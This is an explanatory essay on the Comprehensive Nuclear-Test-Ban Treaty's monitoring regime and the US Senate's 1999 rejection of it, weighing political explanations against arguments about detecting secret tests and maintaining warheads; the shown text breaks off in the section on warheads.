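# Did Verification Science Get the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Ratified?

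## The treaty, its monitoring system and the 1999 vote

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, or CTBT, bans all nuclear explosions, military or civilian, anywhere in the world. The United Nations General Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996, and it opened for signature two weeks later. A 1963 treaty had already banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and a 1974 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union had capped underground tests at a yield of 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. Smaller underground tests, which are the hardest to detect from a distance, were still allowed. The United States had carried out 1,054 test explosions by the time it stopped in 1992, according to *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025), a briefing from the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress.

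The CTBT has never taken legal effect. The US Senate rejected it in October 1999, and eight other states that must ratify it have not done so. Lack of attention to cheating is not an obvious reason, since scientists had worked for decades on detecting hidden tests, and the article on verification fills about twelve of the thirty pages in a published copy of the text, the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996).

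### What the treaty bans

A state that joins the treaty promises not to set off any nuclear explosion, whether or not it is a weapon test, and to stop anyone else from doing so on territory it controls. The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion, but the accepted reading is "zero yield", which bans any self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, however small. US officials told the Senate in 1999 that the negotiating record establishes this reading, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002). Weapons research remains legal as long as it produces no nuclear yield.

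The ban has no end date, but a party can leave on six months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. No party may attach reservations to the treaty's articles, so a government cannot join and exempt itself from a clause it dislikes. President Bill Clinton worked around this by adding six domestic promises, known as safeguards, when he sent the treaty to the Senate in 1997. They included continued research on monitoring and stockpile stewardship, the programme that maintains US warheads by inspection, experiment and computer simulation instead of test explosions. The last was a readiness to withdraw and test if officials could no longer certify a critical type of warhead.

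### How the verification regime works

Monitoring means collecting and analysing data to learn what a state is doing. Verification means judging, from those data and any other evidence, whether the state is keeping its commitments. If instruments record a small tremor near an old test site, locating it and estimating its size is monitoring, while deciding whether it was an earthquake, a mine blast or a breach of the treaty is verification. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2008) also uses "verification" to cover whether the technical capability is adequate to maintain security. Two senators could therefore accept the same figures about sensors but disagree about whether the treaty was verifiable, because they disagreed about how much harm a very small secret test could do.

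The treaty's International Monitoring System (IMS) is planned to have 337 facilities, made up of 321 stations and 16 laboratories. The stations use four technologies. Seismic stations record waves travelling through the ground and are the main means of detecting underground tests. Hydroacoustic stations pick up sound carried through the oceans. Infrasound stations register pressure waves in the air at frequencies too low for people to hear, which allows them to detect distant explosions in the atmosphere. Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. They are slow because the wind has to carry this material to them, but only they can prove that an explosion was nuclear and not chemical.

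Host countries own and operate the stations, under the authority of the treaty organization's Technical Secretariat. The data go to the International Data Centre in Vienna, where staff process them and make both the raw and processed data available to all parties. Each government, rather than the centre's analysts, judges whether a country has violated the treaty, and it may also use information from its own intelligence services.

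Arms controllers call a state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence "national technical means." The treaty expressly allows parties to use them within international law and forbids other parties to interfere with them. The question of how well the ban can be monitored therefore has two answers, one for the IMS alone and one for the IMS plus American intelligence. Outsiders can check only part of the second; the National Academy of Sciences committee, for example, put some of its analysis in a classified annex.

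If consultation between the governments concerned does not resolve a suspicion, any party can request an on-site inspection. The request must rest on IMS data, national technical means or both, and it must name an area of no more than 1,000 square kilometres. The suspected state has 72 hours to explain itself. The Executive Council, made up of 51 member states, must decide within 96 hours of the request. Approval requires at least 30 votes in favour, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The inspectors must reach the country within six days of the request. They have 60 days to inspect, which the council can extend by up to 70 more, and they need a separate council majority before they may drill. The inspected state may shield sensitive installations unrelated to the treaty, but it may not use that right to conceal a violation.

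If an inspection report points to a violation, the parties can suspend the violator's rights under the treaty, recommend collective measures or take the matter to the United Nations, but none of these steps is automatic. No such inspection has taken place, because the right to request one begins only when the treaty enters into force.

### Two legal hurdles

A state first signs the treaty and then formally binds itself by ratifying it. Under the US Constitution, the president can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present consent. If all 100 are present, that takes 67 votes, so 34 senators can block a treaty.

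The treaty enters into force, meaning it becomes legally binding, 180 days after the last of 44 states listed in Annex 2 has ratified it. These states took part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, and had nuclear power or research reactors according to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Any one of them can block entry into force, including India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have never signed. The Arms Control Association (2025), a Washington organisation that supports the treaty, calls the rule "onerous" and blames it for the fact that the treaty is not in force.

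Senate approval in 1999 would therefore not have brought the ban into force. Dannheisser (1999), in *Senate Rejection of Treaty Leaves Much Unresolved*, a report for a US government news service, counted 26 of the 44 required ratifications on the day after the vote. American ratification would have made it 27, with 17 still needed. Other governments might then have followed, but that is speculation.

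### The vote of 13 October 1999

The Senate voted 48 for and 51 against. The Congressional Record's *Closing Remarks of Debate and Roll Call Vote* (1999) lists one other senator, the Democrat Robert Byrd, as answering only "present". The other 44 Democrats voted in favour, as did four Republicans (Chafee, Jeffords, Specter and Gordon Smith of Oregon).

Physics Today's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, Evoking Defeat of Versailles Treaty* (1999) put the shortfall at 19 votes. With a gap that wide, an argument that might have won over three or four wavering senators does not explain the result.

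According to CBS News, the lopsided 1999 vote was the first in which the Senate rejected an arms control treaty, and the last treaty of any kind to fail there had been an aviation agreement in 1983. Comparisons with the Senate's rejection of the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War hold only if minor agreements like that one are excluded.

The rejected treaty went back to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, where it remains pending until senators vote on it again or return it to the president. The United States also remains a signatory. Under international treaty law, which US governments accept on this point, a signatory must not defeat a treaty's object and purpose unless it announces that it does not intend to ratify. For the CTBT, this obligation means not conducting nuclear tests.

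### Where the treaty stands in late 2026

By July 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, according to *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026), an announcement by the CTBTO, the treaty organization in Vienna. Nine of the 44 Annex 2 ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but have no ratification in force, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia had ratified by 2002 but revoked its ratification in November 2023.

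The number of ratifications among the 44 rose from 26 at the time of the Senate vote to 31 in July 2002 and 35 in early 2008. It is also 35 today, because one more state has ratified since then and Russia has withdrawn its ratification.

The 179 ratifications are weaker evidence than they seem that monitoring persuaded countries to join. Most of these countries had already given up nuclear weapons, and with them nuclear testing, under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the new ban required little more of them. The National Academy of Sciences committee observed that the CTBT mainly affects the five states recognised as nuclear powers under that earlier treaty. Of those five, only Britain and France have ratified the CTBT and not withdrawn their ratification.

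The monitoring system operates even though the treaty is not in force. A Preparatory Commission, which the signatories created on 19 November 1996 according to the CTBTO's *Text of the Treaty*, is building the network and running it provisionally. By July 2026 it had certified 307 of the 337 planned facilities. The United States helps pay for the system, although the Senate rejected the treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* puts the request for the US contribution in fiscal year 2016 at $33.0 million. When diplomats met in Vienna in August 2026 for one of the commission's working sessions, The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reported that funding problems threatened the monitoring effort.

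The restraint on testing is also under strain. Lederer (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, that the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume tests. President Donald Trump accused Russia and China of already testing, which both deny.

### What would count as an answer

Whether verification science got the treaty ratified involves two questions. The first is whether, before September 1996, research on detection helped governments agree on a ban that included underground tests and design a system to monitor it. The second is whether that research then led states, above all the United States, to ratify. Success on the first would not guarantee success on the second, because senators had concerns that no sensor could address. The National Academy of Sciences committee examined three technical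 concerns from the 1999 debate: how well the monitoring would work, what other countries might gain from tests small enough to escape it, and whether the United States could trust its own warheads without testing them. Better seismometers could not help with the last concern.

Whether strong verification is necessary for Senate approval is a separate question from whether it is sufficient. If it were necessary, the Senate would have approved no arms treaty with weak verification. If it were sufficient, the Senate would have approved every arms treaty with strong verification.

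The CTBT seems to show that strong verification is not enough to get a treaty ratified, but only if its verification was already strong in October 1999, which supporters and opponents dispute. If it was weak, someone who believes that verification drives ratification would have expected the defeat. Research might also move some votes without being enough to get a treaty ratified on its own. Since the CTBT fell 19 votes short, it would then matter how many votes research could move.

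The treaty's defeat has three competing explanations. Many supporters blame party politics and a hurried Senate procedure, and say the treaty's verification was good enough. Opponents say senators rejected the treaty on its merits, because small tests could go undetected and the United States might need to test its own warheads again. The third explanation is that verification science made it possible to negotiate the ban, but ratification depended on conflicts that better monitoring could not resolve.

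## The view that politics defeated a verifiable treaty

Hours after the vote, President Clinton said that many Republican senators had committed themselves against the treaty "before they ever heard a single witness", according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*. If he was right, evidence about detecting secret tests cannot have had much effect on the result.

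Daryl Kimball has argued this case most fully. In 1999 he ran the Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, an alliance of 17 groups that lobbied for the treaty, so he was writing about a fight he had just lost. But he also blames the treaty's supporters. In the Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong*, he lists their misjudgments alongside senators' poor understanding of the issues, party hostility and Clinton's failure to run a sustained campaign. He also thought the treaty was verifiable. In his view, verification works if a would-be cheat believes that the risk of getting caught outweighs the benefit, and he argued that tests small enough to escape detection teach too little to be worth that risk. Terry Deibel, a foreign policy scholar, agrees with some of this in his 2002 account of the fight for the journal Foreign Affairs, which draws partly on what Senate and White House aides told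 him.

### Two years of waiting

Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in September 1997. It went to the Foreign Relations Committee, whose chairman, the Republican Jesse Helms of North Carolina, could decide whether to hold hearings. In January 1998 Helms told Clinton that he would hold none until the administration submitted two agreements unrelated to nuclear testing: amendments to the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, and the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. Kimball (1998), in *Holding the CTBT Hostage in the Senate*, reported that Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, fully supported the refusal.

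The White House hoped to break the deadlock with Russian help. If Russia's parliament ratified START II, a treaty cutting long-range nuclear weapons, Clinton could send the Senate the ABM amendments that Helms wanted. The Russians did not ratify it in time. Meanwhile, the administration worked to win Senate approval for enlarging NATO. Clinton's impeachment, the air war over Kosovo and allegations of spying at American weapons laboratories followed. Campaigners had been asking for a test ban coordinator since May 1997, but Clinton never appointed one, though he had done so for the NATO campaign. Kimball (1999) complained about this in *How The US Senate Rejected CTBT Ratification*.

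Both camps put off preparing because neither expected a vote, and most senators ignored the subject. Kimball (2009) notes in *Learning From the 1999 Vote on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* that the administration also failed to commission an independent panel to review the technical questions. The National Academy of Sciences published its review in 2002, almost three years after the vote.

### Kyl's quiet canvass

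*The Right Thing for Our Country*, a Washington Examiner article by Matthew Rees of the conservative Weekly Standard, describes from the Republican side how Senator Jon Kyl of Arizona prepared for the ratification fight. In April 1999 Kyl learned that the administration had arranged an international conference on the treaty for that September, and he expected it to open a big campaign for ratification. He and Paul Coverdell of Georgia began sounding out Republican colleagues, and by June they had found as many as 30 opponents. All but one of the 17 Republicans facing re-election in 2000 also said they would be happy to see the treaty defeated in 1999, which would keep it out of their campaigns.

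Kyl said he had 34 "no" votes by 14 September, just enough to block the treaty. Lott and Helms wanted 40 before risking a vote. Helms expected some opponents to give way under White House pressure, as some had over the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. The group had 42 pledges by the end of September according to Deibel, and 44 according to Rees.

The Democrats do not seem to have known about any of this. All 45 of them had signed a letter on 20 July asking for hearings and a vote. Helms replied to one of them, Byron Dorgan of North Dakota, by suggesting that he write to Clinton about the ABM amendments and Kyoto instead. On 8 September Dorgan threatened to plant himself on the Senate floor "like a potted plant" and hold up other business until the leadership scheduled the treaty.

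On 22 September Democratic leaders met Clinton's national security adviser, Sandy Berger, and agreed to request a non-binding resolution calling for hearings and a vote by 31 March 2000. According to Kimball's account for the Arms Control Association, they discussed whether Lott would call a quick vote instead but thought it unlikely.

### Lott's offer

Joseph Biden, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, told the Republicans about the resolution on 29 September. Lott replied by offering ten hours of debate and a vote by 7 October. The Democrats bargained for a few more days and a longer debate. On 1 October the Senate adopted the timetable by unanimous consent, so any one senator could have blocked it.

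The agreement allowed each party's leadership one amendment. Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, used his to attach Clinton's six safeguards, which dated from August 1995. They committed the United States to stewardship, research on monitoring, readiness to withdraw from the treaty, laboratories good enough to attract and retain weapons scientists, the ability to resume testing, and better intelligence on foreign nuclear programmes.

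Two of the six safeguards dealt directly with monitoring other countries, so the resolution the Senate voted down already included a promise of better monitoring. But the safeguards were four years old and offered doubtful senators nothing new. The administration had won over sceptics of the Chemical Weapons Convention by negotiating almost two dozen conditions with them. Deibel thinks the limit of one amendment reassured Helms because it meant the administration could not do the same for the test ban treaty.

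The Democrats accepted such poor terms partly because they had demanded a vote so loudly that they would have looked foolish refusing one. They also expected that if the Senate did not vote in 1999, the treaty would wait until at least the middle of 2001. Biden said that if the treaty had to die, the world should at least know who had killed it. Daschle said afterwards that he had counted on open-minded Republicans to help with revisions.

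Michael Lubell, who handled public affairs for the American Physical Society, said a group of White House advisers saw a vote as "win-win" because Clinton would take the credit if the treaty passed and the party would have an issue for the next election if it failed. Deibel reports that White House staff told Daschle and Biden to reject the offer, but the Arms Control Association's news report says the Democratic leaders accepted it in consultation with the White House. If Lubell is right, political calculation by the treaty's own side helped expose it to defeat.

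Both parties used figures to argue over whether the timetable was fair. Daschle put a list of hearing days and floor days into the Congressional Record (1999), and Helms answered with a count of the hours of floor debate.

| Treaty and year of Senate action | Foreign Relations hearings, days (Daschle) | Floor consideration, days (Daschle) | Floor debate, hours (Helms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and SALT I, 1972 | 8 | 18 | not given |
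| Intermediate Nuclear Forces, 1988 | 23 | 9 | not given |
| Conventional Forces in Europe, 1991 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| START I, 1992 | 19 | 5 | 9.5 |
| START II, 1996 | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | 14 | 3 | 18 |
| Test ban treaty, 1999 | 1 | not given | 22 (scheduled) |

Senators question experts at hearings, so Daschle's figures are a better measure of whether the technical evidence got a fair chance, though they leave out other committees. Helms counted seven hearings on the test ban in all, including three in the Armed Services Committee and three in Governmental Affairs. His 22 hours of debate were scheduled time, and Lott estimated on the last day that the Senate would use only 15 or 16. Kyl (2000) said in *Senator Kyl Speech Opposing CTBT* that the Senate had debated this treaty for longer than START I, START II and the European forces treaty combined. By Helms's figures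 those three took 21.5 hours, so Kyl's claim holds for the 22 hours scheduled but not for the 15 or 16 Lott expected.

### The attempt to call off the vote

The high-profile campaign that supporters had wanted for two years began on 4 October. By Deibel's account, senators of both parties told Clinton at a White House dinner the next evening that he would lose. Dannheisser (1999) reported in *Key Senators Seek Agreement to Put Off CTBT Ratification Vote* that by 8 October both sides agreed the treaty would not get enough votes. By then Clinton had joined the call for a delay.

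On 12 October, 62 senators wrote to Lott and Daschle in favour of putting off the treaty until the next Congress began in 2001. The Republican John Warner and the Democrat Daniel Patrick Moynihan had circulated the letter, and Deibel counts 24 Republicans and 38 Democrats among the signers. Most of the Senate, then, did not want to vote that week. But several prominent signers, including Warner and Richard Lugar of Indiana, had already said they would vote against the treaty, so the letter is not evidence of a hidden two-thirds majority for it. To reach 67, supporters needed the Democrat Robert Byrd and 18 more Republicans.

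Changing the timetable again required unanimous consent. Helms wanted Clinton to withdraw the treaty in writing and promise that the Senate would not take it up again during his presidency. In a letter of 11 October, which appears in the U.S. Department of State's *Clinton Asks Senate to Postpone the Vote on CTBT October 12* (1999), Clinton asked only for a postponement and acknowledged that many senators had "honest disagreements" with the treaty. That acknowledgement is hard to reconcile with his remarks two days later about reckless partisanship.

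President Clinton would not promise to keep the treaty shelved until 2001. His spokesman, Joe Lockhart, argued that the United States could not commit to that regardless of what happened in the world, according to the U.S. Department of State. Kimball adds that such a promise might have weakened the legal basis for the United States to keep observing the ban.

Daschle then offered a promise of his own, with an exception for unforeseen changes in the international situation, and Lott nearly accepted it. Helms, Kyl, Coverdell, James Inhofe and Robert Smith told Lott that they would block any such deal. Smith said on the Senate floor that a postponement would let the White House claim to have saved the treaty, and added, "There is no conservative victory in that." The group also had a legal argument, which Kyl got from Douglas Feith, a Washington lawyer and former Reagan official. The argument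 was that a delay would prolong the obligation of the United States, as a signatory, not to test.

The last way to avoid the treaty's defeat was to block the motion to return to it, after the Senate had set it aside to pass a farm spending bill. The motion needed a simple majority, so with 45 Democrats opposed, five Republicans could have stopped it by producing a tie. The U.S. Department of State's *Senate Moves Toward Rejection of Treaty* (1999) reported that it passed 55 to 45 on straight party lines. The four Republicans who supported the treaty voted for the motion, and so did the 24 who had just asked for a delay. In Deibel's account, Warner explained that Republicans should never have to challenge their leader.

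This procedural vote is the best evidence for the political explanation. Disagreement about sensors or warheads cannot account for it, because senators who wanted a delay on Tuesday had the same technical information on Wednesday. Party loyalty explains why the Senate voted on the treaty that week. It explains less well why 51 senators voted against the treaty, since many of them had made up their minds well before.

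### What the early pledges prove

The hearings ran from 5 to 7 October, three weeks after Kyl had enough votes to block the treaty. Even if supporters had then won over every senator who had not promised Kyl a "no", they would have had 58 votes by Deibel's count of the pledges, or 56 by Rees's, and they needed 67. In September supporters had estimated that they had to win about 15 of 20 to 25 undecided senators. By the end of the month at most 13 non-Democratic senators had not pledged to vote no, too few to supply those 15 votes. Kimball concludes that the debate was effectively over before the hearings finished.

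These counts come from the treaty's opponents, who had reason to look well organised. Senators could also have gone back on their pledges, and Biden hoped that none would want to be the one who killed the treaty. But only four Republicans voted for it, so at least 38 of Deibel's 42 pledges held. Testimony in October, including the weapons laboratory directors' doubts about maintaining warheads without tests, cannot have created the blocking minority. Better testimony might have broken it up, but it would have had to change at least nine senators' minds within a week.

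Kyl's allies replied that senators had listened to experts before the hearings. Kyl and Coverdell had compiled briefing books during August and brought in speakers throughout September. Two retired senior officials of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory flew in from Hawaii. James Schlesinger, who had run the CIA, the Defense and Energy departments and the Atomic Energy Commission, addressed Republican senators over lunch on 21 September. He then spent half an hour with Susan Collins of Maine, a wavering moderate who later voted no. Lott said that nobody had influenced him more than Schlesinger. The background page *united states and ctbt*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, acknowledges that opponents built a detailed and well-researched case about verifiability, whatever the Republican leadership's main motive.

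Clinton was right that many senators had committed themselves before the October witnesses appeared, but they had already heard technical arguments, mostly from one side. As many as 30 Republicans opposed the treaty in June, before the briefing books and the speakers. The briefings may explain much of the rise from 30 to 44. Thirty senators could not have blocked the treaty, while 44 were enough for Helms and Lott to risk a vote. But the briefings cannot explain the first 30. Those senators may have wanted to defeat Clinton, or they may have believed for years that the United States should not give up testing, and the counts alone don't show which.

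Schlesinger testified in public on 6 October that confidence in American warheads would inevitably decline without tests. He also objected that the ban was permanent and said that stockpile stewardship would not be fully operational for another ten years. If he made the same case at lunch in September, the expert whom Lott credited most was talking mainly about American warheads, not about detecting foreign tests.

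Kyl also answered the complaint about haste by pointing out that almost all the Democrats had come out for the treaty at the start of the debate, so they evidently did not need more time to study it. His reply is fair, because if an early commitment shows that a senator ignored the evidence, that applies to the treaty's supporters as well as its opponents.

### Why endorsements and polls moved so few votes

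Thirty-two Nobel laureates in physics signed a letter urging the Senate to approve the treaty, and nine nuclear weapons experts did the same through the Union of Concerned Scientists. The American Geophysical Union and the Seismological Society of America issued a joint statement on the capability to monitor a ban. Deibel summarises the statement as an assurance that the treaty's sensors would make secret testing impossible. Senate Democrats were more careful and admitted that verification would not be airtight.

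Most of the scientists' statements came too late. The geophysicists and seismologists, who knew the most about detection, published theirs on 6 October, when Kyl already had more than enough votes to defeat the treaty. The laureates had signed their letter earlier, but supporters were holding it back until the Foreign Relations Committee acted. Lubell thinks the letter hastened the defeat, because Republicans heard that the White House planned an event around it and called the vote in response. Kimball and Rees say Biden's resolution prompted the vote. Their account is safer because Lubell's dates are unreliable (he calls 30 September a Tuesday, but it was a Thursday).

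Kyl answered the laureates' endorsement with a letter from six former secretaries of defense, who warned that confidence in the stockpile would decline. The laureates had vouched for the reliability of untested warheads, so the two groups contradicted each other. Senators who could not judge the physics could choose the authority they already preferred. About a decade after the vote, Elizabeth Turpen, writing for the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, warned that other factors "can easily trump the technical aspects of the treaty".

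The public also supported the treaty. A June 1999 poll that Kimball's coalition publicised found 82 per cent in favour of Senate approval, including 80 per cent of Republicans, and a separate poll found 75 per cent support in Helms's state. Deibel puts public support at 70 to 80 per cent. Kimball counted more than 120 newspaper editorials for the treaty and fewer than ten against it.

But few voters cared enough about the treaty to change their vote over it. Stanley Greenberg, a Democratic pollster whom Lubell cites, warned that it was a low priority for the public. Conservative activists did care, and in Deibel's account Republican aides feared these activists would revolt if Lott called off the Senate vote.

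*The Senate Republicans' Finest Hour*, an October 1999 editorial in the Washington Examiner, argues that Republicans cannot have been playing politics because polls showed they were voting against public opinion. Rees's reporting suggests that they were, and that Republicans facing re-election wanted the treaty defeated in 1999 because they thought it could hurt them in 2000. An early vote gave the public a year to forget, and the 2000 election was decided on other issues.

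### Would more time have changed the result?

The political explanation combines two claims about why Republicans opposed the treaty. If they opposed it because it was Clinton's, no amount of evidence would have won them over. If they opposed it because they had no time to study it, good evidence might have persuaded them in a longer debate.

The day after the vote, at a press conference published as the Arms Control Association's *Damage Assessment*, veteran arms control lobbyist John Isaacs called the debate "at least three parts politics for every one part substance". He thought Clinton could have won two-thirds of the Senate with at least six weeks to rouse the public and work on key Republicans. He also conceded that if Republicans had been determined to unite against the treaty, ten months would not have helped. Thomas Graham, a former US arms control official who spoke at the same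 event, thought approval "conceivable" after several months of hearings.

The Senate's record is only weak evidence against the more extreme claim. The same Republican leadership had let the Chemical Weapons Convention pass in 1997 at Clinton's request, but as Isaacs pointed out, George H. W. Bush, a Republican, had negotiated and signed that treaty. Kimball does not claim to know what a longer debate would have done. In 2009 he advised the Obama administration to document how the monitoring system and American intelligence could detect militarily significant cheating. That advice makes sense only if evidence can persuade some senators.

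Deibel's own view falls between those of the two parties. He argues that Republicans engineered the defeat, but that the treaty's design gave them the opportunity. Because the ban was total and permanent, senators seemed to need near-certainty before voting for it that stewardship would keep American warheads reliable, that monitoring and inspections would work, and even that the nature of deterrence and war would not change. Nobody could offer such certainty, and research on detection could have eased only the doubts about monitoring and inspections. Senators might still have satisfied themselves that the benefits were worth the risks if the timetable had given them longer to consider the treaty.

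Deibel faults Clinton for not lowering the stakes with a narrower or temporary ban. The American negotiating position once included a ten-year escape clause and an allowance for limited testing, but the administration dropped both under fierce opposition from other governments. Graham said a ban that exempted small tests would have had no chance in the negotiations. He thought a ten-year ban might have been negotiable, but only if the nuclear powers agreed to limit the Non-Proliferation Treaty to ten years as well.

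## The view that the treaty failed on its merits

A week after the vote, John Bolton, who had served in the State Department under George H. W. Bush, wrote in the Taipei Times that the treaty's supporters were blaming partisanship because they could not accept that they had lost the argument. In his view, 51 senators had concluded after careful thought that nobody could verify or enforce the treaty and that it would weaken the United States.

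Jon Kyl gave the opponents' case at length on 8 October, the first day of floor debate (Congressional Record, 1999). He made two largely separate arguments. The first was that other countries could test in secret and gain from it. The second was that American warheads would become less reliable without tests, which would be a problem even if every other country obeyed the ban.

### Secret tests

Critics who worry about cheating argue that very small nuclear tests are useful and that nobody can reliably detect them. They expect the United States to obey the ban but think other countries might not, so they conclude that the treaty would leave the United States worse off.

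Kyl said that effective verification requires high confidence of detecting militarily significant cheating in good time. He argued that the United States could not confidently detect and identify tests of a kiloton or less, and that the IMS would catch larger ones only if the tester made no effort to hide them. A state could hide a test by decoupling, or setting off the device in a large underground cavity to weaken its seismic signal. Kyl said this could reduce the signal by up to a factor of 70, making a 1,000-ton test look like a 14-ton one. A state could also tow a device out to sea and explode it there, and nobody could prove whose it was.

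Trent Lott made the bolder claim that decoupling could make a 70-kiloton test look like a 1-kiloton test, and Jesse Helms said much the same of a 60-kiloton test. In *False and Misleading Claims about Verification during the Senate Debate* (2000), the Columbia University seismologist Lynn Sykes called these figures hugely exaggerated and complained that nobody had challenged them at the time.

Much of Kyl's argument depends on what he counted as militarily significant, which was any test that helps a country maintain its weapons or develop better ones. That includes hydronuclear tests, which can release less nuclear energy than four pounds of high explosive. Kyl thought they helped scientists study weapons physics, check existing warheads and keep up their skills. He was surely right that a test so small would almost certainly escape detection. William Cohen, Clinton's defense secretary,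 disagreed with Kyl less about what the instruments could detect than about which tests mattered, and he set a looser standard. According to the Congressional Record, he admitted that the United States would miss some concealed tests but said it would detect testing on a scale that could undermine the American deterrent.

Kay Bailey Hutchison of Texas argued that the United States would stop testing because it keeps its treaties, while "rogue nations" would continue testing. She quoted Kathleen Bailey of the Livermore weapons laboratory, who said countries were expected under the treaty to "agree not to test weapons they previously agreed not to acquire". Ratification by America's allies did not persuade James Inhofe of Oklahoma, because he was worried about Russia, China and North Korea.

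This part of the argument has a gap, because the ban would have made the United States' position worse only if the country would otherwise have gone back to testing. It had not tested since 1992, so its rivals could already cheat while it abstained, and without the treaty it had no right to request an inspection. Few opponents asked for a return to testing. The State Department's *Congressional Report* (1999) found a consensus among Republican senators that the moratorium should continue. Lugar came closer to asking for one in *Statement by Senator Lugar (R-IN) in Opposition of the CTBT* (1999), suggesting that the most important debate might be over whether to begin limited testing again.

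The treaty would have taken away the freedom to resume testing without first withdrawing from an international agreement. That freedom matters most if American warheads may someday need tests, so the argument about cheating partly depends on the argument about warheads.

Hutchison pointed out that Ronald Reagan and other Cold War presidents had supported banning only tests large enough to detect. Such a ban would have met the objection about detection without new research, by raising the legal limit to what instruments could already record.

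Kyl also doubted that a ban would stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even if every country observed it. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, had told the Senate in 1997 that a country can acquire a basic, bulky bomb without a nuclear test. The United States never tested the design it dropped on Hiroshima. Kyl added that India, Pakistan, Russia, China and France had all ignored the example of the American moratorium and tested after 1992. His evidence for including Russia was weak, because nobody had proved the reports of secret Russian tests.

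### The reported CIA assessment

On 3 October, two days after the Senate agreed its timetable, Roberto Suro reported on the front page of the Washington Post that the CIA could not monitor low-level Russian tests precisely enough to ensure compliance with the treaty. Twice in September, Russia had carried out what might have been nuclear explosions at Novaya Zemlya, its Arctic test site. The agency's analysts could not reach a firm conclusion from the data collected by seismic sensors and other equipment.

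Inhofe read from the article during the floor debate. He said he had asked Cohen and General Henry Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether they could say that the Russians had not tested, and that they had answered no.

The article showed that the CIA could not rule out a very small nuclear explosion, but not that Russia had set one off or that a test large enough to be useful could have gone unnoticed. Sykes points out that seismologists detected no event at the site on 23 September, one of the two suspect dates. He calculates from the sensitivity of the stations that day that any explosion must have been smaller than about one ton, or about 15 tons if the Russians had fully decoupled it. He argues that experiments the treaty permits could teach Russia anything it could have learned from such a test. Lugar repeated a report that the Russians were muffling tests in a large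 granite cave, but Sykes says there is no granite at the test site itself.

Sykes also had little faith in the analysts. In August 1997 the CIA issued an alert that Russia had probably conducted a nuclear test. Seismologists in four countries identified the event as a small earthquake under the Kara Sea. That November the agency conceded that the event was not nuclear, but it would not call it an earthquake. Sykes believes that the same team misinformed senators in 1999, but he infers this from the earlier mistake and offers no direct evidence.

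Kyl already had more than enough pledges to block the treaty when the article appeared. But Suro reported that the CIA had briefed congressional staff before Lott scheduled the vote, so the assessment may have reached some senators earlier. Senators had little public testimony to weigh against it. Sykes counted only one witness who dealt specifically with verification, the CIA's deputy director, General John Gordon, and he testified in a closed session. The intelligence agencies were still preparing a formal estimate, and Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican, asked why the Senate was rushing to vote without it.

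### Definitions, inspections and penalties

Other objections concerned the treaty's wording and procedures. Kyl complained that the text never defines the nuclear explosions it bans. American negotiators had left the definition out on purpose. John Holum, the State Department official responsible for arms control, had told senators in June that specifying the ban in technical terms would have been "extremely difficult, and possibly counterproductive". Kyl feared that a country caught carrying out a hydronuclear test could claim that the treaty allowed it. Such a country could point to earlier drafts that had permitted low-yield experiments. Lugar said that Russia already interpreted the treaty this way.

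The administration's appeal to the negotiating record did not satisfy conservatives. In 2019 the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably carrying out low-yield tests, and the Heritage Foundation's *Russia Likely Conducting Low-Yield Nuclear-Weapons Tests, Intel Chief Says* again listed the missing definition among the flaws that led the Senate to reject the treaty. Better sensors might detect a very small explosion but could not resolve the dispute over whether the treaty permits it.

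Lugar's main complaint about inspections was that each one needed 30 of the Executive Council's 51 votes, so the United States, even if it held a seat, would have to persuade 29 other governments. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Lugar had supported, an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it. He also objected that a country could put 50 square kilometres off limits, a twentieth of the largest area an inspection may cover. He expected disputes like those over Iraq's presidential palaces, where United Nations inspectors had struggled to get access. The treaty forbids a state from using such an exclusion to conceal a violation, but inspectors who cannot enter the area may be unable to tell whether it is doing so.

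More convincing data might persuade some council members who were unsure whether a test had taken place, but it would be less likely to persuade a government that was protecting an ally.

Even a proven violation carried no certain penalty. Lugar said the treaty "simply has no teeth" because sanctions are hard to sustain and permanent members of the Security Council could veto anything stronger. Baker Spring made the same point about Russia and China in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and U.S. Nuclear Disarmament* (1999), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation.

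### Warheads without tests

In their letter, James Schlesinger and the five other former defense secretaries explained why they expected confidence in American warheads to decline. These weapons contain thousands of parts, some radioactive, and their designers expected them to last about 20 years. The laboratories used to replace old designs with new, tested ones before age became a problem. Under the ban they would have to maintain the old designs indefinitely, without exploding one to check a repair.

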